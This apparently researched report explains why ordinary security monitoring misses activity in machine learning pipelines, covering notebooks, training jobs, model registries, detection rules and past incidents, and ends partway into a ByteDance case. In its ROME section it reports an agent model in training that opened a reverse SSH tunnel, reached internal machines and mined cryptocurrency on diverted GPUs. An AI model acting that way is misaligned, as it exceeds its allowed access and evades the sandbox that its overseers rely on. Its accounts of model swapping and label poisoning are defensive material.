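# Security monitoring of machine learning development and deployment pipelines

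## What machine learning platforms do and what security teams normally watch

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data. Code adjusts a set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the outputs fit past examples, and a company then runs the model as a service. Companies that do this regularly tend to use an MLOps (machine learning operations) platform, which is software that manages how models are built, trained, stored, released and run. The pipeline is the automated sequence of steps that turns data into a trained model and puts that model into production. Someone with access to the pipeline may be able to copy a model or swap it for another, so a company has reason to want security visibility over the pipeline. Security visibility means that the security team can see who did what to which model, data or machine, soon enough to act.

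In a large company, the people who build models and the people who watch for intruders usually sit in different teams and work from different records. A hypothetical bank illustrates the scale. It employs 60 data scientists and has 40 models in production, one of which scores card payments for fraud. It runs 300 training jobs a day (five per data scientist), or about 110,000 a year.

### One model from data to endpoint

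Published accounts divide a model's life cycle into different phases. Hawkins and Thompson's *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* lists five (design, develop, test, deploy, manage) and includes data collection and cleaning in design. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MLOps Overview* (2025) lists four, and its design stage consists of agreeing on requirements before anyone prepares data. For monitoring, these divisions matter less than the actions themselves, because logs record actions.

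The bank's fraud model starts with a table of past card payments, each labeled fraudulent or honest. A data scientist removes duplicates, deals with missing values and derives new columns, such as the number of payments on the same card in the past hour. Much of this happens in a notebook, a browser-based document for writing and running code on a remote machine. That machine accesses the bank's data through an execution role, a machine identity that many people often share.

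When the code looks promising, the data scientist submits a training job, which is one run of the code that fits a model to data, usually on rented or shared processors. An experiment tracker records these runs. MLflow, an open-source tracker, stores each run's parameters (settings such as how fast the weights may change), metrics (such as the error on data held back from training) and start and end times in a database or a set of files. It stores the large output files, called model artifacts, separately, often in cloud storage. The most valuable artifact is the file holding the weights. By default, MLflow keeps both the run records and the artifacts in a folder on the machine where the code runs, and there is a shared server only if a team sets one up.

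MLflow also automatically labels each run with an identifier for the user who created it, the name of the source file or notebook and, in some cases, the commit, which identifies the exact version of the code. It does not record the commit when the code runs in a notebook. It also has a function for recording which data set went into a run, but somebody has to call it. These records suit their purpose, which is to let colleagues compare experiments and repeat the good ones. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, gives the same reasons for experiment tracking and adds that teams can roll back to an earlier state when performance drops.

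The Cloud Security Alliance notes that data scientists often have little experience building production software, so a machine learning engineer typically then takes the model and turns it into something other programs can call. The engineer enters it in the model registry, the catalogue from which the company approves and releases model versions. MLflow's registry numbers the versions of each named model from 1 and links each version to the run, logged model or notebook that produced it. A label can mark a version as pending or approved, and a movable alias such as "champion" can point to the version meant for live traffic. Suppose the bank's fraud model is at version 13 and version 14 has passed its checks, which in a well-run pipeline combine automated tests with a manual review. The engineer moves "champion" from 13 to 14, and the services set up to follow that alias switch to the new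 model without any change to their code.

The model now runs behind an endpoint, a service that receives payment data from applications and returns fraud scores. An operations team runs the release pipelines, and a platform team maintains the underlying machines. The service may log its inputs and predictions. If the model's performance degrades, a person or an automatic trigger starts retraining and the cycle repeats, so a new version of the fraud model can be created without human involvement.

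### What a security team watches

The security team's main tool is a SIEM (security information and event management) system, where it collects and searches logs centrally. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a well-configured SIEM also compares the logs with a baseline of normal activity and applies rules and filters to them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which worked on the guidance with the Australian centre and other partners, presents the same advice to American readers in *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation*.

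The SIEM has to convert logs to a common format before any detection rule can work. One product writes the address a connection came from as "src_ip" and another as "sourceAddress", and one log uses local time while another does not. Once the format is consistent, the team can write detection rules, which are stored queries that raise an alert when logs match a suspicious pattern.

The logs come from several sources. EDR (endpoint detection and response) software monitors the processes and files on a laptop or server. "Endpoint" here means the machine, not a model's endpoint. Firewalls allow or block network connections and log them. Cloud providers keep audit logs, which record who performed which action on which object and when.

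Suppose a rule at the bank flags any login from a country where the employee has never worked if a new access key is created within the next hour. At 2:40 one morning, it matches a data scientist's account. An analyst reads the account name, address and time in the alert, then checks what the account did before and after, and whether EDR detected anything unusual on the employee's laptop. The analyst may well phone the employee; the Australian guidance says security teams need the authority to ask users about their behaviour. If the data scientist is working from a holiday flat, the alert was a false positive. Otherwise, the analyst disables the account and begins investigating what the intruder accessed or changed.

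An analyst can investigate only so many alerts a day. Rules that are too sensitive produce what the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call "alert fatigue", in which people miss real incidents or respond late. If the rules are too lax, a real attack triggers no alert, and the team may assume nothing is wrong. The agencies think excess alerts are the more common problem, because teams prefer to collect too much data. They also strongly advise against using the SIEM to store every log a company produces.

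The companion document, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, helps organisations choose which logs to collect by listing 14 categories in rough order of priority. EDR comes first and network devices second. Cloud platforms are eighth, followed by containers (packaged units of software that many training jobs and model services run in) and databases. The list has no category for machine learning platforms, experiment trackers or model registries. The agencies call it incomplete and tell each organisation to adapt it, but a bank that adopted it unchanged would see its data scientists' work only indirectly, through laptops, network traffic and the cloud audit log.

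CISA's Logging Reference Architecture, released in August 2026, distinguishes between using logs to spot suspicious activity in near-real time and using them to reconstruct events after a compromise. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* explains that a log source connected to the SIEM can still be inadequate for both if its data arrives late, lacks key details or carries unreliable timestamps.

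### Management events and data events

Cloud audit logs contain two kinds of entry, management events and data events. A management event records that a resource was created, changed or listed. *Logging management events*, from Amazon's cloud service AWS, also calls these events "control plane operations" and gives configuring security settings and network routes as examples. A data event records an operation on or in a resource, especially reading or writing its contents. The examples in AWS's *Logging data events* include reading, writing and deleting single files in S3, Amazon's file storage service. For the fraud model, the events would divide roughly as follows, although each product draws the line differently.

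| Where | Management event | Data event |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook | Someone starts the notebook's machine | The notebook reads the file of past card payments |
| Training job | Someone starts the job | The job reads training data and writes the weights file |
| Stored model artifact | Someone changes who may open the storage area | Someone downloads the weights file |
| Endpoint | Someone points the endpoint at another model version | An application sends in a payment for scoring |

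Data events usually far outnumber management events. The bank's 300 training jobs a day produce 300 management events for starting jobs. If each job reads 1,000 files, a plausible assumption, the same jobs produce 300,000 data events, and the fraud endpoint adds another for every card payment it scores. AWS warns that data events are often high in volume. It charges extra for them and logs them only if a customer asks, whereas it logs management events by default.

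The cheap half of the log therefore records when resources are created or rearranged, while the expensive half records downloads of the weights file, the clearest sign of model theft. The *Priority logs* list is similarly selective. For the operation that reads a file from S3, the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends sending only errors to the SIEM, and a thief with valid credentials causes no error. The same table also recommends all server access logs and all web access to S3 storage, so a team that followed it fully might still catch some successful reads in those logs.

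### Why a performance dashboard is not security visibility

Data scientists already monitor their models, but they and security teams use the word "monitoring" differently, which causes confusion. Data scientists track accuracy (how often the model is right), drift (a change over time in the incoming data, or in how the data relate to the right answer) and latency (how long the model takes to respond). For language models, they also track the quality of the generated text and the frequency of invented or inappropriate answers. The Cloud Security Alliance lists Prometheus and Grafana, two tools for collecting and charting such measurements, as common choices. Data scientists use the charts to decide whether to repair or retrain the model.

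Suppose someone copies the weights of the bank's fraud model. The model still scores payments exactly as before, so accuracy, drift and latency do not change. Or suppose someone replaces version 14 with a model that behaves identically except that it never flags payments to one merchant. Overall accuracy might shift by less than its normal daily variation, and the bank would not know the true accuracy for some time anyway, because it often learns that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains. The drift chart also jumps in December without any intruder, because people shop differently then.

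The charts can help a security team. Corrupted training data may well show up as a fall in accuracy, and a flood of automated queries as a rise in latency, so an analyst who already suspects something would want to see both. But the charts don't identify a person or an account, so the analyst needs a second record to trace a change in accuracy or latency to somebody's action. The logs of inputs and predictions, which the Alliance recommends for auditing among other things, are similarly limited because they show what the model received and returned, but not who changed the model in between.

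The security team's monitoring tools, in turn, don't measure how well a model performs. A data scientist can learn from an audit log that an authorised engineer released version 14 at ten o'clock on a Tuesday, but not whether version 14 catches more fraud than version 13.

### Early proposals for audit records

Proposals to keep security records for machine learning go back at least to *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018), the written version of a 2018 keynote. Papernot, then at Google Brain, started from the old principle of secure design that a reliable record of a breach can sometimes replace elaborate machinery to prevent it. An audit system needs such records and a way to analyse them afterwards, and the first step is to decide what to log based on what the system must protect.

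For training, Papernot's example was PATE, a privacy method that divides sensitive data among many "teacher" models, which vote on the labels used to train a "student" model. The system saves the vote counts, and an analyser later calculates how much of the privacy budget (the agreed limit on what the training may reveal about any one person) each part of the process used. For inference, when the model answers requests, Papernot suggested logging queries that match or nearly match training data. Many such queries in a short time could mean that someone is testing whether particular people's records were in the training set. Papernot wrote that nobody knew how to distinguish the queries of someone preparing to copy a model from those of an ordinary user, and that the design of audit systems for machine learning was "still largely an open problem". The logs would also have to be tamperproof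 because attackers would target them, but Papernot considered this a conventional security task.

These examples concern the learning algorithm and the queries, so the bank could not use them to find out which account started a job or downloaded a file. Two years later, a proposal from Microsoft came closer to a security team's daily work. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) reported on interviews at 28 organisations. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees and the other ten were small or medium-sized. Ten of the 28 were cybersecurity firms and two were banks. At each organisation, the researchers interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person.

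Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives 25 out of 28, but its findings and table give 22 out of 25.) Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst explained the priorities: "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box." When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations picked training data poisoning, and none picked an attack on the machine learning supply chain or software dependencies.

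The sample is small and leans heavily towards security-conscious organisations, mostly in the United States and Europe, with no start-ups. Any resulting bias probably makes the field look better prepared than it was. The interviews also dealt mainly with attacks on models, so they are only indirect evidence about pipeline logging.

Siva Kumar and colleagues described machine learning environments as "illegible" to security analysts. They wanted developers to identify the "high impact activities" in their systems, carry out the attacks their organisation feared most, and check that the resulting log entries could be traced back to the attack. They also wanted the entries to be exportable to an ordinary SIEM, where analysts could keep them for later investigations. They proposed that analysts share detection logic in a common format, as analysts already did for conventional attacks with Sigma,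 an open format for detection rules. When Hawkins and Thompson examined MLOps platforms for IBM some years later, they still found a lack of public rules for detecting misuse of these platforms.

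## Why ordinary security monitoring misses work on models

Suppose the bank learns in March that someone replaced its fraud model in February. An analyst trying to reconstruct what happened could get stuck at any of four points, and each needs a different fix.

| What failed | How it would look at the bank | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing recorded the action | Code in a notebook made the change, and no log contains that code | Create a record where the action happens |
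| The record never reached the security team | The experiment tracker lists the run, but the SIEM does not | Send the record to the SIEM |
| The security team had the record but could not interpret it | The SIEM shows that a shared role overwrote a file, but not that the file was the live fraud model | Add the missing context, such as the person and the model |
| Analysts understood the record, but nobody had to act on it | An analyst suspected a swap and found no one with the authority to withdraw the model | Name an owner for the model and for the response |

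A company can easily spend money on the wrong fix. A better detection rule won't help if the tracker's records never reach the SIEM, and collecting more of the storage log only makes analysts' work harder if they can't interpret it.

### What a notebook leaves behind

Missing records are most common in notebooks. *Characterising Bugs in Jupyter Platform* (2025) describes how code travels through Jupyter, a popular notebook program. A data scientist types a few lines into a box called a cell and runs it. The browser sends the code to a notebook server, either as an ordinary web request or over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so both sides can send messages at any time. The server passes the code to the kernel, the process that runs it, and the result travels back the same way.

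Ordinary tools record little of what happens in a notebook session. If the session uses HTTPS, a network monitor can record when a laptop connects to the notebook server, for how long, and how much data passes, but it can't read the code. One connection may stay open all day and carry hundreds of cells. EDR on the notebook's machine records the kernel starting, but running a cell doesn't start a new process unless the code launches a separate program. Depending on the product, EDR may still record which files the kernel opens and which addresses it contacts.

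*Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024), a paper from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, reports that Jupyter's encrypted and fast-changing WebSocket traffic is difficult even for Zeek, a leading open-source network monitor, to analyze. Zeek's developers had only started work on reading WebSocket messages. Jupyter's own logs mostly help with usability and performance problems. The paper therefore proposes that the Jupyter project adopt a new network traffic monitor and a new tool inside the kernel that logs users' commands.

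The saved notebook file is a poor substitute for such a log. *CRANE-LLM* (2026), a study of notebook crashes, explains that people can run cells in any order within one kernel session, and that the kernel keeps the results in memory throughout. If a data scientist runs a cell, then rewrites it and saves the notebook without running it again, the file contains the new code, which never ran, in place of the code that did. Jupyter also has no built-in way to save the kernel's full state, so restarting the kernel destroys any evidence in its memory.

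Software can record this activity if someone builds or configures it. *Observing Fine-Grained Changes in Jupyter Notebooks During Development Time* (2025) describes a plugin that researchers wrote to study how people program. It saved the source code of each cell as it ran, along with the session, the notebook's name and the time. Its records would be weak evidence against a user, because the plugin runs in that user's browser. JupyterHub, the multi-user version of Jupyter, can log events such as server activity, but only after an administrator configures where the events go, according to its *Event logging and telemetry* page.

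Some commercial platforms do better. Databricks, which sells a data and machine learning platform, has shown how to group the notebook commands in its logs by session and run a code scanner over them, for example to find passwords that a notebook prints to the screen. Datalayer's software, which lets AI agents operate Jupyter notebooks, has an optional audit function that can record every piece of code the kernel runs. If the recording fails, the agent continues working, which is sensible for the data scientists but means that a security team has to watch for gaps in the record.

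Administrators have tended to worry more about who can get into a notebook than about what happens inside it. *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (Thomas, Kandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the San Diego Supercomputer Center, whose policy treats a notebook as "a backdoor into the user's account". Users were starting notebooks with default settings, which sent everything over unencrypted HTTP, so an eavesdropper could steal the notebook's address and password. The center ran an education campaign and recommended encrypted connections, but found that people who have to do something complicated "will do the easy insecure thing they've always done".

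The center therefore built Satellite, a server between the browser and the notebook that gives each notebook its own encrypted web address. It has run since autumn 2020, and more than 60 people used it in a class that year. Satellite makes eavesdropping much harder, but its scripts only route traffic, and Thomas and colleagues list usage metrics as future work. Traffic between Satellite and the notebook still crosses the center's internal network unencrypted, so a monitor could in principle read it there. The center is considering encrypting that traffic too, which would protect users further but stop a network monitor from reading it.

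### Machines that last for hours

Training jobs create a similar gap. In a managed training service, the cloud provider operates the machine and the customer supplies the code and settings, so the bank's security team may be unable to install EDR. Where it can, data scientists may object that EDR slows their jobs. The NCSA paper warns that security monitors could slow scientific computing to an unsustainable degree. If the bank's 300 daily jobs average two hours each and a monitor slows them by 3%, the bank pays for 18 extra machine-hours a day, often on expensive processors.

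When a job ends, the provider usually deletes the machine and any logs that nobody arranged to copy elsewhere, which may have existed for only two hours. Investigators who start three weeks later can't examine the disk the way they could examine an employee's laptop. EDR products that learn what is normal for each machine also have little time to do so, because each job runs on a new machine.

### Records that stay with the data scientists

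Other records are kept but never reach the SIEM. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) examines how practitioners turn prototypes into running systems. Five of them described adding logging to their training and prediction code because they could no longer watch it run on remote machines. They stored the logs in databases and viewed them in dashboard tools such as Grafana and Tableau. Three had set up automatic alerts to engineers for odd behavior. These teams had in effect built a second monitoring system, used for debugging.

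That second system is itself split across several products. According to *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), products such as Arize and Fiddler track predictions and the data going into models, while others such as Monte Carlo and Datadog track tables and data-processing jobs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of academic and industry literature, found that tools made for machine learning often don't monitor the underlying machines, so teams add separate tools to do it. One night's retraining of the fraud model could leave traces in four products, and the security team would need a connection to each. A review from November 2026, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, still lists open interfaces between monitoring tools as a gap.

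There are good reasons to keep some of these records out of the SIEM. Practitioners in *It Comes in Notebooks* said that privacy and security requirements sometimes ruled out monitoring predictions or keeping an audit trail. The inputs to the bank's fraud endpoint are customers' card payments, and copying them all into the SIEM would let many more employees see them. The bank could instead send the time, calling account and model version of each request, without the payments.

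### Entries that nobody can interpret

Security teams look for unusual behavior, but much ordinary work on models would look alarming elsewhere. In most departments of a bank, the security team should question an employee who runs unfamiliar code on a remote server and then copies 50 gigabytes from storage, but a data scientist may do both routinely. Kelley, writing from inside the Jupyter project, says in *Securing Notebooks* that "Remote Code Execution is the Feature." Security teams normally rank remote code execution among the worst things an intruder can achieve.

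This makes simple rules impractical. Suppose the bank raises an alert whenever an account moves more than 10 gigabytes, and a tenth of its training jobs do so. The rule produces 30 alerts a day, or about 11,000 a year. If one real theft happens that year, the analysts have to find it among 11,000 similar alerts. Cao (2024), presenting the NCSA paper at a supercomputing conference, described similar conditions on the center's network, where users bring their own code, workloads change quickly and real attacks are a small share of heavy traffic.

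Shared execution roles make it hard to tell who took an action. When a data scientist starts a notebook or training job on SageMaker, AWS's machine learning platform, they attach a role to it, and the notebook or job then acts as that role. The log entry for starting the job can identify the data scientist, but later entries, such as one for reading card payment data, record the role. If all 60 of a bank's data scientists use the same role, a file read logged at 3:10 a.m. could have come from any of them or from an automated job running at the time.

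The storage log may also fail to show which model is involved. *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins's 2025 follow-up to IBM's earlier research, found that an intruder who wants to replace the file behind a model in SageMaker's registry needs write access to the storage area but only read access to SageMaker itself. The registry would therefore still list the fraud model as version 14, approved by the same engineer on the same date. If the bank has paid to record data events, the storage log would record that a role wrote a file with a long and probably meaningless name. An analyst who doesn't know that the fraud endpoint loads that file has no reason to care about the entry.

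Opening a weights file doesn't help much, because it can hold millions of numbers and harmless retraining may change nearly all of them. Comparing versions 13 and 14 would show that they differ, but not whether version 14 ignores payments to one merchant.

Some model files also contain instructions. Python's pickle format, for example, saves an object as a series of steps for rebuilding it. Loading the file runs those steps, which can call other code. JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024) found that most model formats then in use could run code on loading, including one that doesn't use pickle, from the popular machine learning library Keras. Other formats store only the model's numbers. The log of a file transfer looks the same for a dangerous file as for a safe one, but if the machine that loads the file is monitored, an analyst might see the model service start an unexpected program or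 contact an unfamiliar address.

*Towards Secure MLOps* argues that standard malware detection is insufficient for MLOps platforms. In its two examples, from 2019 and 2020, researchers fooled detectors that rely on machine learning. The examples are good reasons to distrust such detectors, but they don't measure how well a malware scanner works on a model file.

Even the readable parts of a notebook are hard to review. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (Jiang, Pressato and colleagues, 2025) examined 587,381 changes to 8,647 notebooks from 376 popular public GitHub projects. The standard tool for comparing versions of code failed on them because a notebook file stores results and other data next to the code. Regenerating one picture can show up as thousands of changed lines. In one case, the fix swapped two values in a single line, but the file also contained new numerical output and a new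 run number for every cell. The researchers had to extract the Python code and compare its structure, then classify 230 bugs by hand. A reviewer at the bank who approves notebook changes without a tool that isolates the code has to search through the same clutter.

The hardest case for the security team is when every log entry is accurate and every action is permitted. JFrog describes pipelines that retrain a model when its data set changes and release the new version if it passes evaluation. Anyone who may edit the data can therefore change the model in production without touching its code or the registry. Suppose a data scientist at the bank relabels 500 fraudulent payments to one merchant as honest. The data scientist's account has permission to edit labels, correcting them is part of the job, and retraining follows automatically. No security rule matches, but the new model may miss some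 of that merchant's fraud. Changing a training setting, such as how heavily the model weighs rare cases, could have a similar effect.

The eventual damage may not look like an attack either. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Hidden Security Threats Lurking in Your Machine Learning Pipeline* (2025) points out that a team may blame the model's decline on natural drift in the data. The people monitoring its accuracy would then retrain it, possibly on the same corrupted labels.

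### Alerts without an owner

Once an analyst suspects a swap, someone has to decide how to respond. To find out whether anyone at the bank meant to replace the file last night, the analyst would have to ask the data scientist, the machine learning engineer, the operations team and the platform team, because each knows only part of the answer. Disabling the shared execution role would stop an intruder, but it would also block 60 data scientists and perhaps the retraining of all 40 production models. Few analysts would do that at three in the morning without approval. Moving the "champion" alias back to version 13 is less drastic, but the analyst probably lacks permission and can't tell whether version 13 is sound.

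*It Comes in Notebooks* reports that poor communication between development and operations teams weakens monitoring even where logs and alerts are good. Security monitoring adds a third team that has to communicate with the other two. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a related problem, in which someone with few permissions in the tool that stores data versions has many in the tool that releases software, and can use those to influence what goes into production. An administrator who looks at only one of the tools might find nothing wrong.

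*Towards Secure MLOps* summarizes a 2022 proposal by Zhang and Jaskolka that divides security duties among business leads, data engineers, data scientists, two kinds of operations engineer and others. That seems better than leaving everything to a security team that doesn't know the models, but the bank still has to decide which of these people is on call at night.

### Public detection rules since January 2025

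Security teams usually start from detection rules that vendors and researchers publish. But in January 2025, Hawkins and Thompson reported a lack of public rules for the machine learning platforms they studied, which included Azure Machine Learning and Google's Vertex AI. They added that companies had often overlooked security in the rush to adopt AI. Their paper offered guidance on writing rules, and Hawkins promised rules for Azure Machine Learning, SageMaker and MLflow in a conference talk later that year, *Becoming the Trainer*.

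Vendors have since added more detection rules. Elastic, which sells a SIEM and publishes its rules, has one called *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal*. It raises an alert when an account attaches a role to a notebook, training job or pipeline for the first time in seven days. An intruder might do this to gain the permissions of a more powerful role. Elastic's *Update v8.19.29*, from 2026, lists the rule as new. Another rule, *AWS SageMaker Notebook Lifecycle Configuration With Suspicious Script Content*, inspects the scripts that run with full administrator rights when a notebook's machine starts.

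Many of the other additions concern Bedrock, AWS's service for using ready-made AI models. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Untrusted Model Imported or Marketplace Endpoint Registered* covers models brought in from outside. Datadog's *Amazon Bedrock discovery attempt by long term access key* flags accounts that try to list models and training jobs and are refused. Two Elastic rules, dated October 27, 2026 on the rule-republishing site detection.fyi, flag a single account using Bedrock from places too far apart for one person.

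So the January 2025 statement is out of date for AWS. The newer vendor rules mostly detect suspicious accounts and changes to the platform's settings, which helps against stolen credentials. But none of the rules named here links an overwritten file in storage to a production model, and none could detect the 500 false labels.

These rules can also flag normal work as suspicious. Elastic warns that legitimate new users and pipelines will trigger its role rule. Because the rule looks back only seven days, a data scientist who returns from a two-week holiday and starts a job as usual would trigger it too. Elastic also lists machine learning engineers' routine work as a source of false alarms for its rule on imported models.

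### Whether the problem is new

The Cloud Security Alliance describes the threats to machine learning as "an entirely new class" that calls for fundamentally different defenses. Other practitioners think the threats arise because companies have neglected ordinary cloud and software security. Muir, a researcher quoted in Dark Reading's *Jupyter Notebook Ripe for Cloud Credential Theft, Researchers Warn*, said that campaigns like the one in the article almost always begin with an insecurely deployed service. That service was Jupyter in this campaign and had earlier been Redis, a widely used database.

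The known flaws in notebook software support Muir. Jiang and colleagues searched 40,962 code changes in 156 Jupyter infrastructure projects and found 62 security fixes. Of these, 19 repaired failed protection mechanisms and 17 repaired access control. Fourteen of the 19 concerned cross-site request forgery, an old web problem in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send unwanted commands. They also collected 60 vulnerability reports published from 2015 to 2024, and most of the serious ones involved web or access control issues. They found no security issues in the notebook documents themselves.

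This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the method favored ordinary flaws. Jiang and colleagues used a keyword search to narrow the set to 400 candidates, had a language model match each one to a standard list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, and discarded those that didn't match. That step would probably have removed any flaw specific to machine learning. Published vulnerability reports have a similar bias. JFrog distinguishes implementation flaws, which a developer can fix, from inherent ones, which come from how a format or process works. A pickle file that runs code when loaded is working as designed, so there is nothing to patch and usually no report.

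JFrog examined six open-source platforms and reported more than 20 vulnerabilities, only some of which require knowledge of machine learning to spot. On Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow, the default settings required no login, so anyone who could reach the platform over the network could run code on it. Recognizing that danger takes no knowledge of machine learning. NVIDIA notes that JupyterLab, Jupyter's newer interface, is meant for a single user and that its developers tried to balance security with ease of use. A company that puts JupyterLab on a shared network is no longer using it under the conditions for which the developers chose the defaults.

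Several of the causes in this section are familiar security problems. Short-lived machines without EDR, shared roles, storage logs that nobody turned on, and uncertainty over who responds to an alert also trouble companies that have never trained a model. Model files that run code resemble office documents with macros or software packages from strangers, which security teams have dealt with for decades, although a data scientist may not expect a file of numbers to run code. Notebooks are a less clear case. Jupyter lacks a kernel audit tool, but the NCSA paper suggests modeling one on an existing system that records what users type in remote command-line sessions, so the fix would be familiar. The overwritten model file is a case of software tampering, and the missing link between file and model is mostly a record-keeping problem.

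Ordinary security monitoring fails for changes that take effect through training. When someone alters conventional software, a reviewer can read the changed code and can sometimes rebuild the program to check that the result matches. Nobody can read a weights file that way, and retraining may not reproduce it exactly. Jiang and colleagues found notebooks that gave different results on each run even after their users had fixed the random seed. The bank's existing tools can record who relabeled the 500 payments and when, but somebody who understands card fraud has to judge whether the new labels are wrong.

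## What past incidents recorded and who noticed them

Companies seldom publish what went wrong inside their machine learning platforms or how they found out. Five incidents from 2024 to 2026 have public accounts detailed enough to compare. The useful facts in each are what happened, how long it lasted, which system recorded it, who noticed it, and which missing record would have shortened it. Identifying that record always takes some judgment, because nobody can rerun an incident with better logs.

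The evidence is uneven. The team that ran the affected servers wrote the account of ROME. Evidence on the ByteDance case comes from people on opposite sides of a dispute, and evidence on the other three incidents comes mostly from companies that sell security products.

### ROME and the firewall alert

*Let It Flow* (2025), by a joint team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, a language model that works as an agent, carrying out tasks by running commands and using other software. Part of the training used reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task in a sandbox, an environment meant to be closed off from everything else, and receives a score. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. For each attempt, called an episode, the software keeps a trace of what the model did and the output it got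 back.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network. Others looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses a computer's processors to earn digital money. The team met urgently and at first treated the alerts as a conventional security incident, such as a badly configured limit on outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside.

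The violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own system measurements and the reinforcement learning traces. The traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the model was calling tools and running code. The logs of those episodes showed that the model had started the steps that led to the traffic. In one episode, it had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection to an outside machine that can carry commands back in. A firewall rule against incoming connections doesn't stop such a tunnel, because the connection starts inside the network. The model had also diverted GPUs, the main processors used in training, to cryptocurrency mining. The task prompts contained no requests for tunnels or mining.

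Matching by time is weak evidence when many episodes run at once. If the bank's 300 daily training jobs last two hours each, about 25 are running at any moment, and a firewall timestamp alone would leave all of them as possible sources. The team's sandbox software can run tens of thousands of environments at once. The logged tool calls are much better evidence because their content shows what caused the traffic. The team hasn't published those logs, and its account of the incident omits how many episodes were involved and whether a file inside a task's environment could have prompted the model's behavior. The file's possible role matters for AI safety, but a security team would need the same traces either way to find the episode responsible.

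*Let It Flow* gives no dates for the incident, so outsiders can't tell how long the team spent looking for a nonexistent intruder. The team reports that its first signal came from security monitoring, not from the training curves, which show how well the model is learning. That is unsurprising, because a model can mine cryptocurrency and still complete its task.

A log of outgoing connections, with the episode's identifier in each entry, would have helped most. The team could have used it on the first morning to test the theory that someone had broken in from outside. The sandbox software already had a component for controlling each sandbox's outgoing traffic, which would have been a natural place to write the log. *Let It Flow* doesn't explain how the traffic got past that component, or whether its limits were switched on at the time.

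### ShadowRay 2.0 and the idle-looking GPUs

In the ROME case, the security tools raised an alarm that nobody could explain at first. In the next campaign, the victims' platform displayed the intruders' commands, but apparently nobody was reading them.

Ray is open-source software that spreads Python programs over a cluster of machines. A user submits a job through a web interface, and Ray runs it on machines with spare capacity. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe intruders who submitted their own jobs to Ray clusters that were open to the internet. The interface required no login, so the intruders only had to find it. Their jobs mined cryptocurrency, searched for cloud credentials and opened remote-control connections. Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo, which sells software that protects running applications, including Ray, and so benefits if readers think the danger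 is large.

Lumelsky and Elbaz count "more than 230,000" exposed Ray servers in one place and "over 200,000" in another, and say that some are honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to attract attackers. They contrast this with a few thousand servers when Oligo first wrote about the flaw in March 2024, but they call the increase tenfold in a caption, which would put the earlier number nearer 20,000. They confirmed only "a portion" of the exposed servers as vulnerable or already compromised, and don't say how many.

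Oligo identified the campaign in early November 2025 and found evidence that it could have been running for about 14 months, since September 2024, though not on any particular cluster for that long. One remote-control connection had stayed open for 22 hours. The intruders distributed their software from an account on GitLab, a code-hosting site, until GitLab removed the account on November 5 after Oligo complained. By November 10 they were using GitHub instead, so a detection rule that matched downloads from the old account would have been useful for a few days at most.

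Ray's own job history was the clearest record of the intrusion. It listed the jobs, including those that opened remote-control connections, along with their error messages. The intruders also read the history and used the error messages to correct failed jobs. The history didn't show who had submitted the jobs, because nobody had logged in. Lumelsky and Elbaz don't describe any cluster owner who noticed the jobs without help.

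Ray's utilization chart was misleading on at least one cluster, where it showed 0% GPU use while 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were occupied. Lumelsky and Elbaz conclude that a mining program was using the GPU as a subprocess, which Ray's chart didn't reflect. A data scientist who loads a model into a notebook and leaves it idle can produce the same two readings, so they don't prove that mining took place. The mining jobs in the history make it likely, and per-process measurements from the GPU itself could have confirmed it. Several other clusters showed 99% processor use. A standard load alert might have caught those, but machine learning teams also want their clusters to be busy.

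A higher cloud bill is another possible warning. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of an A100, a GPU that the intruders particularly wanted, at $3 to $4 an hour. Running eight of them nonstop for 30 days would cost about $17,000 to $23,000. But the bill rises only if the owner would otherwise have shut the machines down, so a company that rents its cluster by the month would pay the same with or without the miners.

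Ray's maintainers dispute that the missing login is a vulnerability. They say that Ray is meant for a "strictly-controlled network environment" and that "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster." Public vulnerability databases list it anyway, as CVE-2023-48022. (A CVE number identifies a publicly known software flaw.) Both positions are defensible, but if a scanner reports the flaw, the owner finds no fixed version to install. In JFrog's terms, the flaw is inherent because the danger comes from where people put the interface.

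The owners' SIEM had no record of each job submission and the address it came from. If all the bank's 300 daily jobs come from known internal addresses, an alert on a job from any other address would rarely be false and would deserve immediate review. An accurate list of exposed servers would have been even more useful, because the owners could have closed the interface before anyone submitted a job.

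### ByteDance and the faults that looked random

A rule about unfamiliar addresses wouldn't help against someone with authorized access, as in the case of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Many of the facts in that case remain in dispute.

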